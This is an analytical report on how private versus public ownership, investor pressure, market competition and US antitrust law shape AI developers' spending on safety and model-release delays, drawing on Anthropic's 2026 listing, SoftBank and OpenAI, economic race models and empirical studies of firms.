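A safety measure that costs a firm money also costs its owners, so how long the firm keeps it depends partly on how patient the owners are. Many people expect private owners to be more patient, because a few investors who know the business can wait years for a return, while the stock market reacts within minutes. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all built their businesses under private ownership. If private ownership protected their safety spending, Anthropic gave up some of that protection when it listed in November.

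### Pressure from the stock market

A listed US company reports its results every quarter. Analysts forecast its revenue and profit, and the share price often drops if the company falls short. Managers can avoid a small shortfall by postponing some costs. Safety work is easy to postpone, because the harm from skipping it usually comes later, if it comes at all.

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed more than 400 finance executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*. About 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet a profit target. More than half said they would delay a new project even if this slightly reduced the company's long-term value.

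According to thezvi, Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter of 2026 was 11%, or about $1.8 billion of profit. By the earlier estimate, the staff it moved to safety work in November cost about $38 million a quarter in pay, or 2% of that profit. The six-week delay in the earlier example cost $2.3 billion in sales. If half of that would have been profit and it all fell in one quarter, the delay would cut the quarter's profit by more than 60%.

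A low share price also makes a company cheaper to take over. A buyer can replace its managers, and an investment fund can campaign for seats on the board even if nobody buys the company. Managers who want to keep their jobs therefore have a reason to avoid measures that cost money for months before they bring any benefit.

Shareholders in a listed company can also sue if they lose money on bad news that they claim the company hid. The risk of being sued encourages listed companies to disclose delays early, which helps rivals plan their own releases. It also makes a listed company's statements about safety more believable, since inventing a delay could lead to a lawsuit. Private investors can sue over false statements too, but private companies make fewer statements that investors could challenge in court.

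### Pressure from private backers

A private company has no daily share price, but a developer that spends more than it earns has to raise money from investors often, and they reassess its value each time. If it sells $50 billion of shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, its existing owners give up 4% of the company, compared with 5% at a valuation of $1 trillion. A delay that unsettles investors just before a funding round could therefore cost the owners more than $10 billion.

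A private company also depends more on each backer. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, has put $64.6 billion into OpenAI, according to NDTV Profit's *SoftBank's 16% Rout Puts Its $64.6 Billion OpenAI Bet Under The Scanner* (2026). SoftBank is listed and borrows heavily. Stanciuc (2026), in *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*, cites a Bloomberg report that SoftBank had borrowed more for OpenAI than the $10 billion it sought. If SoftBank's shares fall far enough, it may find it harder to fund OpenAI, so stock market pressure can also affect a private company.

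Large backers may also have other interests in the company. Yeni Şafak notes that Google and Amazon are shareholders in Anthropic, supply its computing capacity and resell its models. They earn more when customers use Claude more, whether or not Anthropic makes a profit. Google also sells competing models, so it might not mind if Anthropic slowed down.

A private company that wants to hold back a model can show its investors confidential test results that explain why the model isn't ready. A listed company generally can't share important information with only a few chosen shareholders, so it has to publish the evidence or ask shareholders to trust it.

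### Investment and innovation

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) tested whether listing makes firms neglect the long term by comparing listed US firms with private firms of similar size in the same industries. The private firms invested 6.8% of their total assets a year and the listed firms 3.7%. Private firms also increased investment much more when their opportunities improved. The differences were greatest in industries where share prices react most strongly to news about profits, which suggests that fear of that reaction partly caused them.

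The comparison measured investment by the growth of fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment. *Investment Differences Between Public and Private Firms* (Feldman, Kawano, Patel and colleagues, 2021) used US corporate tax returns and found instead that listed firms invested more than comparable private ones, especially in research and development. Firms also put a larger share of their investment into research after they listed, and cut research investment after they went private.

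The second study is probably more relevant to AI developers, because research is risky and a lender can't seize it if the project fails. Selling shares is often the best way to pay for it. A listing can therefore help a developer pay for safety research, but it helps just as much with the capability research that safety work competes with.

Firms that choose to list may differ from those that stay private in ways researchers can't see. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, reduced this problem by comparing firms that applied to list and went ahead with firms that applied and then withdrew. Withdrawal might be a sign of weakness, so Bernstein used changes in the Nasdaq index over the two months after each firm applied, since a falling market leads more firms to withdraw, whatever the quality of their research.

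After firms went ahead with a listing, citations per patent, a common measure of patent quality, fell by about 40%. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. But the listed firms also hired new inventors and bought more technology from other companies, so they may not have become less innovative overall.

Departures could matter more for AI safety, since few people have the skills and some joined a developer because of its values. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, some because they thought it had pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself. At least one, Jacob Coxon, spoke at a protest outside the company's headquarters on its first day of trading. He had resigned before the listing, so it can't have caused his departure, though others may leave once they can sell their shares.

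### Injuries under different owners

Two studies of workplace injuries test more directly whether pressure from shareholders weakens safety. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) uses injury records that American workplaces reported to the government. It compares listed firms that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts with firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. Firms that barely meet a forecast are more likely to have cut costs or pushed their workers harder to do so.

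Injury rates were roughly 5% to 15% higher at the firms that just met or narrowly beat their forecasts. If 40 in every 1,000 workers are normally injured each year, that would mean up to six more injuries. These firms also gave employees more work and made unusual cuts in optional spending. The pattern was stronger where unions had less presence and where an employer's insurance premiums depended less on its injury claims. The study does not prove that the forecasts caused the injuries, because a rush of orders could both tire workers and lift profits to the forecast level.

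Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021) studied the opposite change, from listed to private, in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*. A private equity firm buys a whole company, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and plans to sell it some years later. After such firms bought listed US companies, the companies' workplace injury rate fell by 11% to 15% of its earlier average. This would fit the idea that leaving the stock market relieved managers of short-term pressure, but the new owners may also have managed the workplaces better.

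Private equity has had a worse effect on safety in nursing homes. Gupta, Howell, Yannelis and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* that private equity ownership raised deaths among short-stay patients by 11%. Staffing and compliance with care standards also fell. Worker injuries cost employers money through insurance and lost output, but a nursing home may lose little money when a patient dies sooner. Private owners can wait for safety spending to save them money, but they have no more reason than other owners to pay for safety that benefits only outsiders.

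None of these studies covers a decision like postponing a new AI model. A 10% rise in the injury rate also harms far fewer people than the accidents AI developers say they fear. The studies are most relevant to routine work, such as monitoring and testing, which managers can trim at the end of a quarter without outsiders noticing.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Risk factors took up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News. A long list helps protect the company against lawsuits by making it harder for shareholders to claim they weren't warned, so the number of pages is a poor measure of how much Anthropic worries about safety or expects to spend on it.

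Several of the warnings describe safety as a business cost. Besides saying that its precautions could slow its progress, Anthropic said it might find dangerous abilities only after releasing a model and then have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). It also said it might not be able to insure itself against a catastrophe. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, it doubted that even the whole insurance industry would have enough capacity.

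Anthropic also warned that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could damage the industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation, so its own precautions can't fully protect its shareholders.

Talking about safety can also hurt a firm politically. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes Anthropic's warning of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The company had already experienced some of this in its dispute with the Defense Department. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, a federal district court ruled in August that the government's actions were retaliatory and violated Anthropic's right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the "supply-chain risk" label, and Anthropic asked the full court to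 rehear the case. The company warned that, even if it won, the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

thezvi read the prospectus closely and concluded that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators but would not slow down unless the whole industry did. He also thought it was playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced a six-week delay on its own. The company may have changed its mind, or it may have wanted to sound like a normal business while it was selling shares. It may also have found a short delay easier to afford with $81 billion of new money. In any case, the prospectus was a poor guide to what the company did next.

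Investors had mixed reactions to the warnings. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times (*Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026) that the more immediate question was how "model misbehavior" would affect the company's ability to grow. On that view, safety matters to shareholders because failures could stop the company from growing. Yeni Şafak reports that estimates of Anthropic's value fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October, and links the drop to slower growth and falling prices.

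Anthropic was still able to sell its shares after giving these warnings. It sold them at $83 each, and they opened 34% higher, at $111.50. The buyers may have approved of the company's caution, or they may have ignored the risk section and bought because revenue was growing quickly.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's shareholders have much less power than those of most listed companies. thezvi describes five classes of share:

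| Class | Holders | Rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public | A share of profits and ordinary votes |
| N | Google, Amazon and a charitable fund | The same, but without votes |
| F | The founders together, through one share | 50.1% of ordinary votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election of most directors |
| E | Employees, mostly in proportion to shares they pledge to charity | Votes on special matters |

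The founders' single share keeps 50.1% of the vote however many new shares the company sells, so they could maintain a safety delay even if the holders of every other share voted to cancel it. They can also block any takeover. The arrangement will end eventually, and thezvi expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have left.

The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, written in June before the company published its filing, said that no company of this size had ever let such trustees elect most of its board. But thezvi reports that the founders and employees together can overrule them. He also thinks the Trust looks well suited to running a company but not specialised in AI safety.

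This structure protects the founders if they choose to delay, but it gives others little power to make them do so. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) points out that ordinary shareholders have to trust the founders to do the right thing for humanity. If the founders decided that Anthropic had to speed up to stay in front, shareholders who wanted more caution could not stop them.

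Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a US company form whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. If shareholders argue that delaying a profitable model wasted their money, Anthropic's directors can reply that the law requires them to consider the public too. But only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, shareholders in a listed company must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to bring such a suit. Many investment funds could meet that condition, though courts rarely overrule directors who are well informed and have no personal interest in the decision.

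Anthropic's investors can't vote out its founders, but they can ask for a higher return before they lend or invest. The company has promised to pay suppliers far more than it earns, so it may have to sell more shares or borrow again. If its share price fell, each new share would raise less, and staff paid partly in shares would earn less. According to thezvi, its bonds were rated just below investment grade, the level that many cautious investors require.

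### OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta

OpenAI's business has also been a public benefit corporation since October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints its directors and can replace them. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, the directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security. On paper, this protects costly safety decisions more strongly than a duty to balance the mission against returns.

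OpenAI's history shows how such protection can fail. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, many with shares they hoped to sell soon, and large investors pressed for his return. He returned within five days, and most of the board left. The board was not trying to delay a model, so this wasn't a direct test of a safety commitment. But it shows that employees and investors can defeat a board that has full legal power over a private company.

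In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, citing safety concerns, according to NDTV Profit's *SoftBank Share Price Tanks 13%, Kioxia Falls 10%*. That makes sense if he expects a listing to make it harder to hold back for safety reasons. But Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI also wanted to see how the market received Anthropic, and it had another reason to wait because it is missing its revenue targets.

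Alphabet and Meta are ordinary listed corporations, but their founders control them through shares with extra votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% at Meta. Alphabet earns so much from advertising that the sales lost by delaying a Gemini model for six weeks would barely affect its quarterly results. Anthropic, by contrast, earns "substantially all" of its revenue from AI, according to its prospectus as quoted by Yeni Şafak.

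| Developer | Legal form | Who can outvote other owners | Other large income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed public benefit corporation | The founders | None |
| OpenAI | Private public benefit corporation | A nonprofit, which appoints the board | None |
| Alphabet | Listed corporation | Two founders | Advertising |
| Meta | Listed corporation | Its chief executive | Advertising |

Most listed firms have no controlling owner, but ordinary shareholders can't replace the board at any of these four companies. The studies of listed firms therefore probably overstate how much pressure these developers face from shareholders to cut safety costs. A company's need for new money may be a better guide to the pressure it faces. Alphabet and Meta should find it easiest to afford a delay, although neither is legally structured to put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic and OpenAI have made more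 formal promises about safety but rely much more on outside money to compete.

### The rise in Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's shares rose $14.57 (15.9%) on the day it announced its delay and closed at $106.45, still below the price at which they first traded eleven days earlier. Other good news came out the same day, so it is hard to credit the delay with the rise, and the trading record raises further doubts.

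The shares had traded on only six days before the announcement, which gives five close-to-close returns. They fell by an average of more than 7% a day in the four days after their debut. If 7% was an ordinary daily swing, then with only five earlier returns to compare against, an abnormal return would have to be at least 22% to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The actual abnormal return was about 14%.

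The timing within the day also makes it harder to attribute the whole rise to the essay. Nolan reports that the shares were up about 7% when the market opened, after Amodei had published his essay. Investors usually react to important news within minutes, so the further rise of about 8% between the opening and the close is more likely to have come from something else, such as the general recovery in AI shares or buying by funds that track the MSCI indexes.

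Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company didn't confirm them, and some experts thought the claims were exaggerated or based on errors. Investors who believed the rumours may have bought the shares because they now thought Anthropic's technology was further ahead than they had assumed.

This problem would remain even without rumours. When a developer says it needs more time to make its next model safe, investors may infer that the model is unusually powerful. The share price could then rise even if they expect the developer to lose customers because of the delay. An event study measures the combined effect of both expectations on the price.

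The likely effect of a six-week delay is also very small compared with ordinary price movements. If the delay costs $2.3 billion and the company is worth $1 trillion, its shares should fall by about 0.2%. Even for an established company whose shares typically move 3% a day, a researcher would need more than 1,000 such announcements to detect an effect of that size reliably. An event study could detect only a much larger effect, such as the fall in share price if investors decided that the company had permanently lost its place among the leaders because of a delay.

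### The fall in SoftBank's shares

OpenAI has no share price, so some people use SoftBank's as a substitute. SoftBank's shares fell more than 14% during the day on Monday 14 September and closed down 10.72%, according to Mint's *SoftBank share price tumbles 14%*. Over the weekend, Amodei had called for slower AI development, and Altman had agreed. Euronews' *SoftBank shares plunge as calls grow to slow AI development* (2026) linked the fall to these calls in its headline.

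Investors also learned that weekend that Altman had decided not to list OpenAI in 2026. The delay hurts SoftBank, which has large debts to pay and must wait longer before it can easily sell its OpenAI shares. Mint also mentions worries about SoftBank's borrowing, competition between developers and recent security breaches. Some of the fall may therefore have had little to do with slower development.

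SoftBank was down nearly 12% that day, while the South Korean chipmakers SK Hynix and Samsung Electronics were down about 5.4% and 4%, according to NDTV Profit. If we treat the chipmakers' losses as the effect of the day's news on AI shares generally, the listing decision and the debts could explain the remaining seven or so percentage points of SoftBank's fall.

Chipmakers sell to every developer, so they lose money if the whole industry buys less equipment, whichever developer is ahead. The fall in their shares suggests that investors feared a general slowdown. Amodei had asked companies to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI had backed him. SoftBank's shares therefore can't show what happens to a developer that slows down alone.

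The fall in SoftBank's shares is more relevant to the claim that a common slowdown protects the leading developers. If investors had believed this, the shares should have risen on the news, since SoftBank has a stake in OpenAI, one of the leaders. The fall is only weak evidence against the claim, because other events that weekend could also have moved the shares.

SoftBank's shares also move sharply without safety news. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's debut, they fell by as much as 16.58%, more than on the day of the September calls. Japan's main share index was down about 4% that morning, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had fallen 3% overnight. Investors were worried that AI spending might not pay off, and no developer had announced a delay.

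## Few competitors or many

The cost of a safety measure depends partly on how many rivals a firm has. A developer that holds back can lose customers to any of its rivals, and more rivals give those customers more places to go. But customers who want a careful supplier also find one more easily when they have more to choose from. Economists have reached different conclusions about competition and safety, largely because they have modelled different kinds of harm.

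### Holding back against four rivals

The two-firm contest described earlier extends to any number of firms. If n equally strong firms compete and only one spends a share s of its effort on safety, that firm's chance of winning is

(1 − s)^r / [(1 − s)^r + n − 1]

Suppose r is 5 and one of five firms spends 10% on safety. Its chance falls from 20% to about 13%, so it loses 36% of its business. Against a single rival, the same decision cuts its chance from 50% to 37%, a loss of 26%.

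| Firms | Chance if nobody holds back | Chance if one firm spends 10% on safety | Share of its business lost | Gain to each rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 37.1% | 26% | 12.9 points |
| 3 | 33.3% | 22.8% | 32% | 5.3 points |
| 5 | 20% | 12.9% | 36% | 1.8 points |
| 10 | 10% | 6.2% | 38% | 0.4 points |

When a firm with half the market reduces its effort, total effort in the market falls noticeably, so each unit of its remaining effort wins a larger share, whereas a firm with a tenth of the market barely changes the total. In this example, the loss grows with the number of rivals but never exceeds 41%, so most of the increase comes between two firms and five.

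The smaller firm loses less in dollars, about $7 billion a year in a $100 billion market, compared with $13 billion for the larger firm. But if every firm must spend $10 billion a year on training its next models, the cautious firm in the five-firm market has less than $3 billion left for everything else, while the one in the two-firm market has $27 billion.

### A race in which more firms means less safety

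Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms competing to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt every firm. They find that splitting a fixed amount of resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and a catastrophe becomes more likely.

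A simplified version of the contest gives a rough idea of why. Suppose r is 1, the winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the share of effort it spent on safety, and a firm gains only if it wins and its AI is safe. Two firms would each put a third of their effort into speed and five would each put in 44%, so the chance of disaster would rise from 33% to 44%. Extra speed improves a small firm's chance of winning by a larger proportion, while the added risk is the same whatever the firm's size.

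Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, they expect to lose but race anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the researchers work, quotes Dziuda explaining that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

For example, suppose AGI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm $150 billion, and otherwise earns the winner $100 billion. A firm with no competitors would expect to lose $25 billion by building it, so it would stay out. If four others are racing regardless, the firm expects to lose $75 billion if it stays out. Joining gives it a one-in-five chance of winning and cuts the expected loss to $65 billion.

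In the Chicago model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety. Above the critical market size, extra resources make the outcome more dangerous.

The researchers find that a firm can sometimes benefit from credibly committing to a slower pace, because its rivals should then slow down too. The contest example may overstate the loss because it assumes that rivals don't react. How much real developers would react is unknown. In a market of five firms, each firm is a smaller part of the competition its rivals face, so one firm's restraint probably gives the others less reason to slow down than it would in a two-firm market.

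Gan likewise finds that developers race harder as their number grows, because each considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates. With three developers, each ignores two-thirds of that danger. In Gan's baseline scenario, a common rule that maximised the three developers' joint payoff would lengthen the race from 18 months to 69 and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. The finding that developers race harder when there are more of them assumes that an extra developer adds no danger of its own. If it does, each may put less compute into research, but total risk still rises in Gan's examples.

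### A market in which firms compete on safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies businesses that build products on a model supplied by one AI developer, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such accidents cost an agency money through fines or a damaged reputation. Each agency can reduce its accidents by paying for extra safety training on its own data, and the developer can train the model further before selling access.

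If the agencies do some of the training themselves, each chooses a safety level of

(β × b × A / λ)^(1/(1 + β))

Here λ is the price of a unit of training, b measures how costly accidents are for a poorly trained model, and β measures how fast training reduces them. Competition acts through A, which measures how much an agency's profit falls when its cost per sale rises. An agency with higher costs than its rivals loses sales to them, so competition gives agencies an extra reason to avoid accidents.

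Tsoy finds that agencies spend more on safety than the amount that would maximise the industry's total profit. If their products are partial substitutes (γ = 0.5 in Tsoy's notation) and β is 1, two agencies would each invest about 15% more than that amount, and five would each invest about 53% more.

Yet with five firms, each invests about 17% less than with two. A firm with more rivals sells less, so it gains less from cutting its cost per sale. Its profit before safety spending is also about 61% lower, so safety takes roughly twice as large a share of it. In this example, competition makes the firms as a group spend more than they would like and leaves each one less able to pay.

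The frontier developer in Tsoy's model is the supplier, which has no rivals in the main analysis and does not pay directly for accidents. It invests in safety because a safer model lets it charge higher fees, but it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose it sells subscriptions and keeps half the gain from each deal, and its training carries over only partly to customers' tasks (ρ = 0.5). If the agencies still do some of the training, the developer invests a quarter as much as would maximise the industry's profit. It invests more when it has more customers, since one round of training improves all their products.

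### Why the models disagree

| Assumption | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Tsoy |
|---|---|---|
| Who competes | Developers racing to build AGI | Businesses using one developer's model |
| What safety uses up | Resources that would have bought speed | Money, with no loss of speed or usefulness |
| Who suffers from a failure | Every firm | The firm whose product failed |
| What firms compete for | Being first | Continuing sales |

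The third assumption probably matters most. If one travel agency's accident drove customers away from every agency equally, no agency could gain on its rivals by avoiding accidents, and most of the competitive reason to invest would disappear. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and studies smaller errors that become rarer with more training.

Frontier developers face both situations. They sell products to customers who notice when a model deletes a file, and they are racing to build more powerful systems whose worst failures would harm everyone. Competition could therefore push them to make current products more reliable while discouraging them from delaying the next model. Europe's top antitrust enforcer has taken a more favourable view of competition, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

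### Competition and conduct in other markets

In 2004 the economist Andrei Shleifer argued in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* that competition often spreads conduct that people condemn, such as child labour and bribery. If one firm bribes customs officials to let its goods in cheaply, it can undercut honest firms. Those firms must then pay bribes too or lose sales, even if their owners dislike bribery. Shleifer also thought that competition could improve conduct in the long run, because it makes societies richer, and people with more money are more willing to pay for ethical behaviour. He supported his argument with examples but didn't measure how large either effect is.

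In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 testing stations in New York State. Stations with more local competitors passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Drivers want their cars to pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which station drivers choose.

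The researchers thought this pressure to be lenient was strongest where firms can't compete freely on price, as in a market with regulated fees. AI developers can win customers by cutting prices instead. But a customer who wants an AI model to skip its safety checks is in much the same position as a driver who wants a pass.

Companies that issue bonds usually pay for their own ratings. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Becker and Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies' ratings became more generous and worse at predicting which companies would default. Competition may make a reputation for accuracy less valuable by reducing the future profits that the reputation protects.

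The ratings study may be more relevant to auditors of AI developers than to the developers. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September relies on audits. If developers choose and pay their auditors, more competition between auditors could lead to more lenient reports.

Flammer found the opposite pattern in a 2015 study of US manufacturers. Sharp cuts to import tariffs in some industries between 1992 and 2005 let foreign rivals sell more cheaply in the United States. American firms in those industries increased their social responsibility efforts relative to firms without such tariff cuts, apparently to set themselves apart from competitors they couldn't easily beat on price. A careful AI developer facing cheap models from abroad might do the same. But the study measured a broad range of programmes, many of them much cheaper than withholding a product.

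In all three empirical studies, firms under pressure moved towards what paying customers seemed to want. Drivers and bond issuers wanted leniency, while some buyers of manufactured goods seem to have wanted responsible suppliers. This suggests that competition should improve AI safety where a failure would harm the buyer and weaken it where a failure would harm outsiders.

### How many rivals an AI developer has

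The number of competitors depends on what a developer gives up. Only a few companies could quickly replace a withheld frontier model, so a training delay mainly helps the other leading developers. If a model refuses a fairly simple request, the customer can turn to dozens of others, including open models, though each refusal usually loses the developer little business.

Developers of open models also limit how long the leaders can hold back together. Epoch AI estimates that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If a 90-day wait before using new models for research set each leader back 45 days, as in the earlier example, the leaders would lose more than a third of that lead. They would lose less if the followers partly depend on copying what the leaders release, since the followers would then slow down too.

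In Gan's model, full openness would also slow development. If every developer published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its own research added. Developers would then slow to the pace they would have agreed on. Gan warns that real releases come late, leave some research private and reach foreign rivals, so current open models probably add competitors without ending the race.

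Customers can switch easily for now, and many large companies already pay more than one developer. This suggests a fairly high r, which makes restraint more damaging to a developer's market position. That value may fall as AI agents learn users' habits and become part of companies' daily work. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) lists such switching costs among the advantages of moving first, along with user data and the help that a better model gives its developer's researchers. High switching costs protect a developer that already has customers, but they make it harder for one that releases late to win customers back.

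In Choi and colleagues' model, two firms decide whether to release an AI system now or test it first and release it later. The firm that releases first gains a larger market share, but the firm that waits can learn from what happens to its rival's system if the two use similar technology. Each firm therefore hopes the other will take the risk, which can lead to too little early release. Where the first-mover advantage is strong and testing is reliable, both may instead release too early.

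Waiting to release a model may not always let a firm learn from its rivals' mistakes. Anthropic was ahead when it restricted Mythos Preview, so it had no rival's release to learn from. A firm in the lead has to find mistakes by testing.

Rivals are harder to count when some are also suppliers. Google competes with Anthropic but also earns money from Anthropic's sales. Suppose Anthropic pays Google 30 cents of every dollar it earns. When a customer moves a dollar of spending from Claude to Gemini, Google gains only 70 cents before costs, so it benefits less from Anthropic's restraint than OpenAI does. However, a developer that gives up rented computing capacity during a delay may struggle to get it back from a supplier such as Google or SpaceX, which may want it for its own models.

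### Why few firms can agree more easily

The temptation to cheat on a shared safety commitment grows with the number of firms. If every firm in the contest spends 10% on safety, they all keep their original shares, but a firm that secretly stops gains at the others' expense. With two firms and r at 5, its share rises from 50% to 63%, an increase of about a quarter. With five firms, its share rises from 20% to 30%, an increase of almost half.

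Cheating is also easier to hide in a larger group. When one of two firms suddenly releases a much better model, the other knows whom to suspect. In a group of five, each firm has to trust four others. A cheat among five also takes only 12% of each honest firm's business, compared with 26% in a two-firm market, so each has less reason to respond by abandoning the agreement.

Choi and colleagues find cases where each firm releases early only because it expects the other to, and would wait if it expected the other to wait. In these cases, a believable promise to wait could be enough to stop the race. In other cases, a firm gains by releasing early whatever its rival does, so an agreement needs penalties as well as trust.

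Outside evaluators could make promises more believable by checking training runs. Gan cites a two-firm study by Fudenberg and Koh, who found that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace. The White House accord provides for audits but sets no limit on speed, so it doesn't solve this problem. Five of its six signatories develop frontier models (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), and the sixth is Nvidia.

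### What antitrust law allows

If a few firms can agree to be careful, they can also agree to raise prices or stop improving their products. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, therefore bans agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of the firms' reasons. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing benefits to competition against harms.

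A company that delays on its own makes no agreement, so section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't apply. A joint pause is riskier because a court could treat it as an agreement to restrict output. Safety may not be a good defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's defence that its ban on competitive bidding prevented unsafe buildings, because competitors can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

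Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can usually collect three times their losses. If customers proved that a joint pause had cost them $1 billion, the companies would owe $3 billion. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act can limit damages for joint research to actual losses, but Felstead notes that the Act excludes agreements to restrict output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, also describes the existing protections as partial.

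Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. Such reviews often take months, according to the online forum Just Security, so a six-week pause could end before the answer arrived. The department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They asked for public comment on new guidance in February 2026, according to the Mercatus Center at George Mason University.

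Sharing technical information carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing on the pace of development. A 2014 statement by the two agencies said that properly sharing cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls this a useful model for AI, but says it doesn't necessarily cover agreements on pace or release timing. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

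Amodei wanted a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new rules and an antitrust exemption. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules.

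Mondaq reports that Jonathan Kanter, the former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said genuine safety collaboration doesn't require an antitrust exemption. That may be true of joint tests and warnings about security flaws, but his statement doesn't settle whether rivals may agree to delay training their models. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern.

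Even a sympathetic government can't remove all the antitrust risk, because private plaintiffs can sue without its approval. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit that accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress. Only Congress could reliably protect a joint pause from such suits. US courts generally protect companies that lobby together for a law, even one that would limit competition, so developers can jointly ask Congress to impose a pause that they might not be allowed to agree on themselves.

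A developer may also decide on its own to match a rival's delay. Judges sometimes infer a secret agreement when companies act alike and there is other evidence of coordination, such as private discussions about their plans. A developer that wanted to follow Anthropic's delay would therefore be at less legal risk if it could show that its own test results led it to wait.
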